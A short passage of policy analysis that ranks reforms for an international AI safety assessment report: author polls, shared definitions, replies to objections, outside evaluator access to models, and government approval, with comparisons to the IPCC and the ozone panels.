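Bengio and his co-chair Maria Ressa could introduce the first two, the poll and the definitions, in their next reports without asking any government. The poll comes first because writers need to know how much their colleagues agree before choosing a confidence level. Published replies to objections rank lower only because they take longer. Answering only the most important objections in detail, as the InterAcademy Council advised the IPCC to do, would keep the work manageable.

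Giving outside evaluators access to the models would add the most information, because it is the only procedure on the list that produces new evidence about them. It ranks sixth because an assessment body cannot arrange it alone. It should come first for a parliament, which can require companies to grant that access.

Government approval might prevent another refusal like that of the United States, which declined to back the 2026 edition. But a government that refuses to back a report it could not change could do more damage if it had a say over every sentence. The ozone panels did not need government approval because a treaty required governments to consider their findings, but no such treaty exists for AI.
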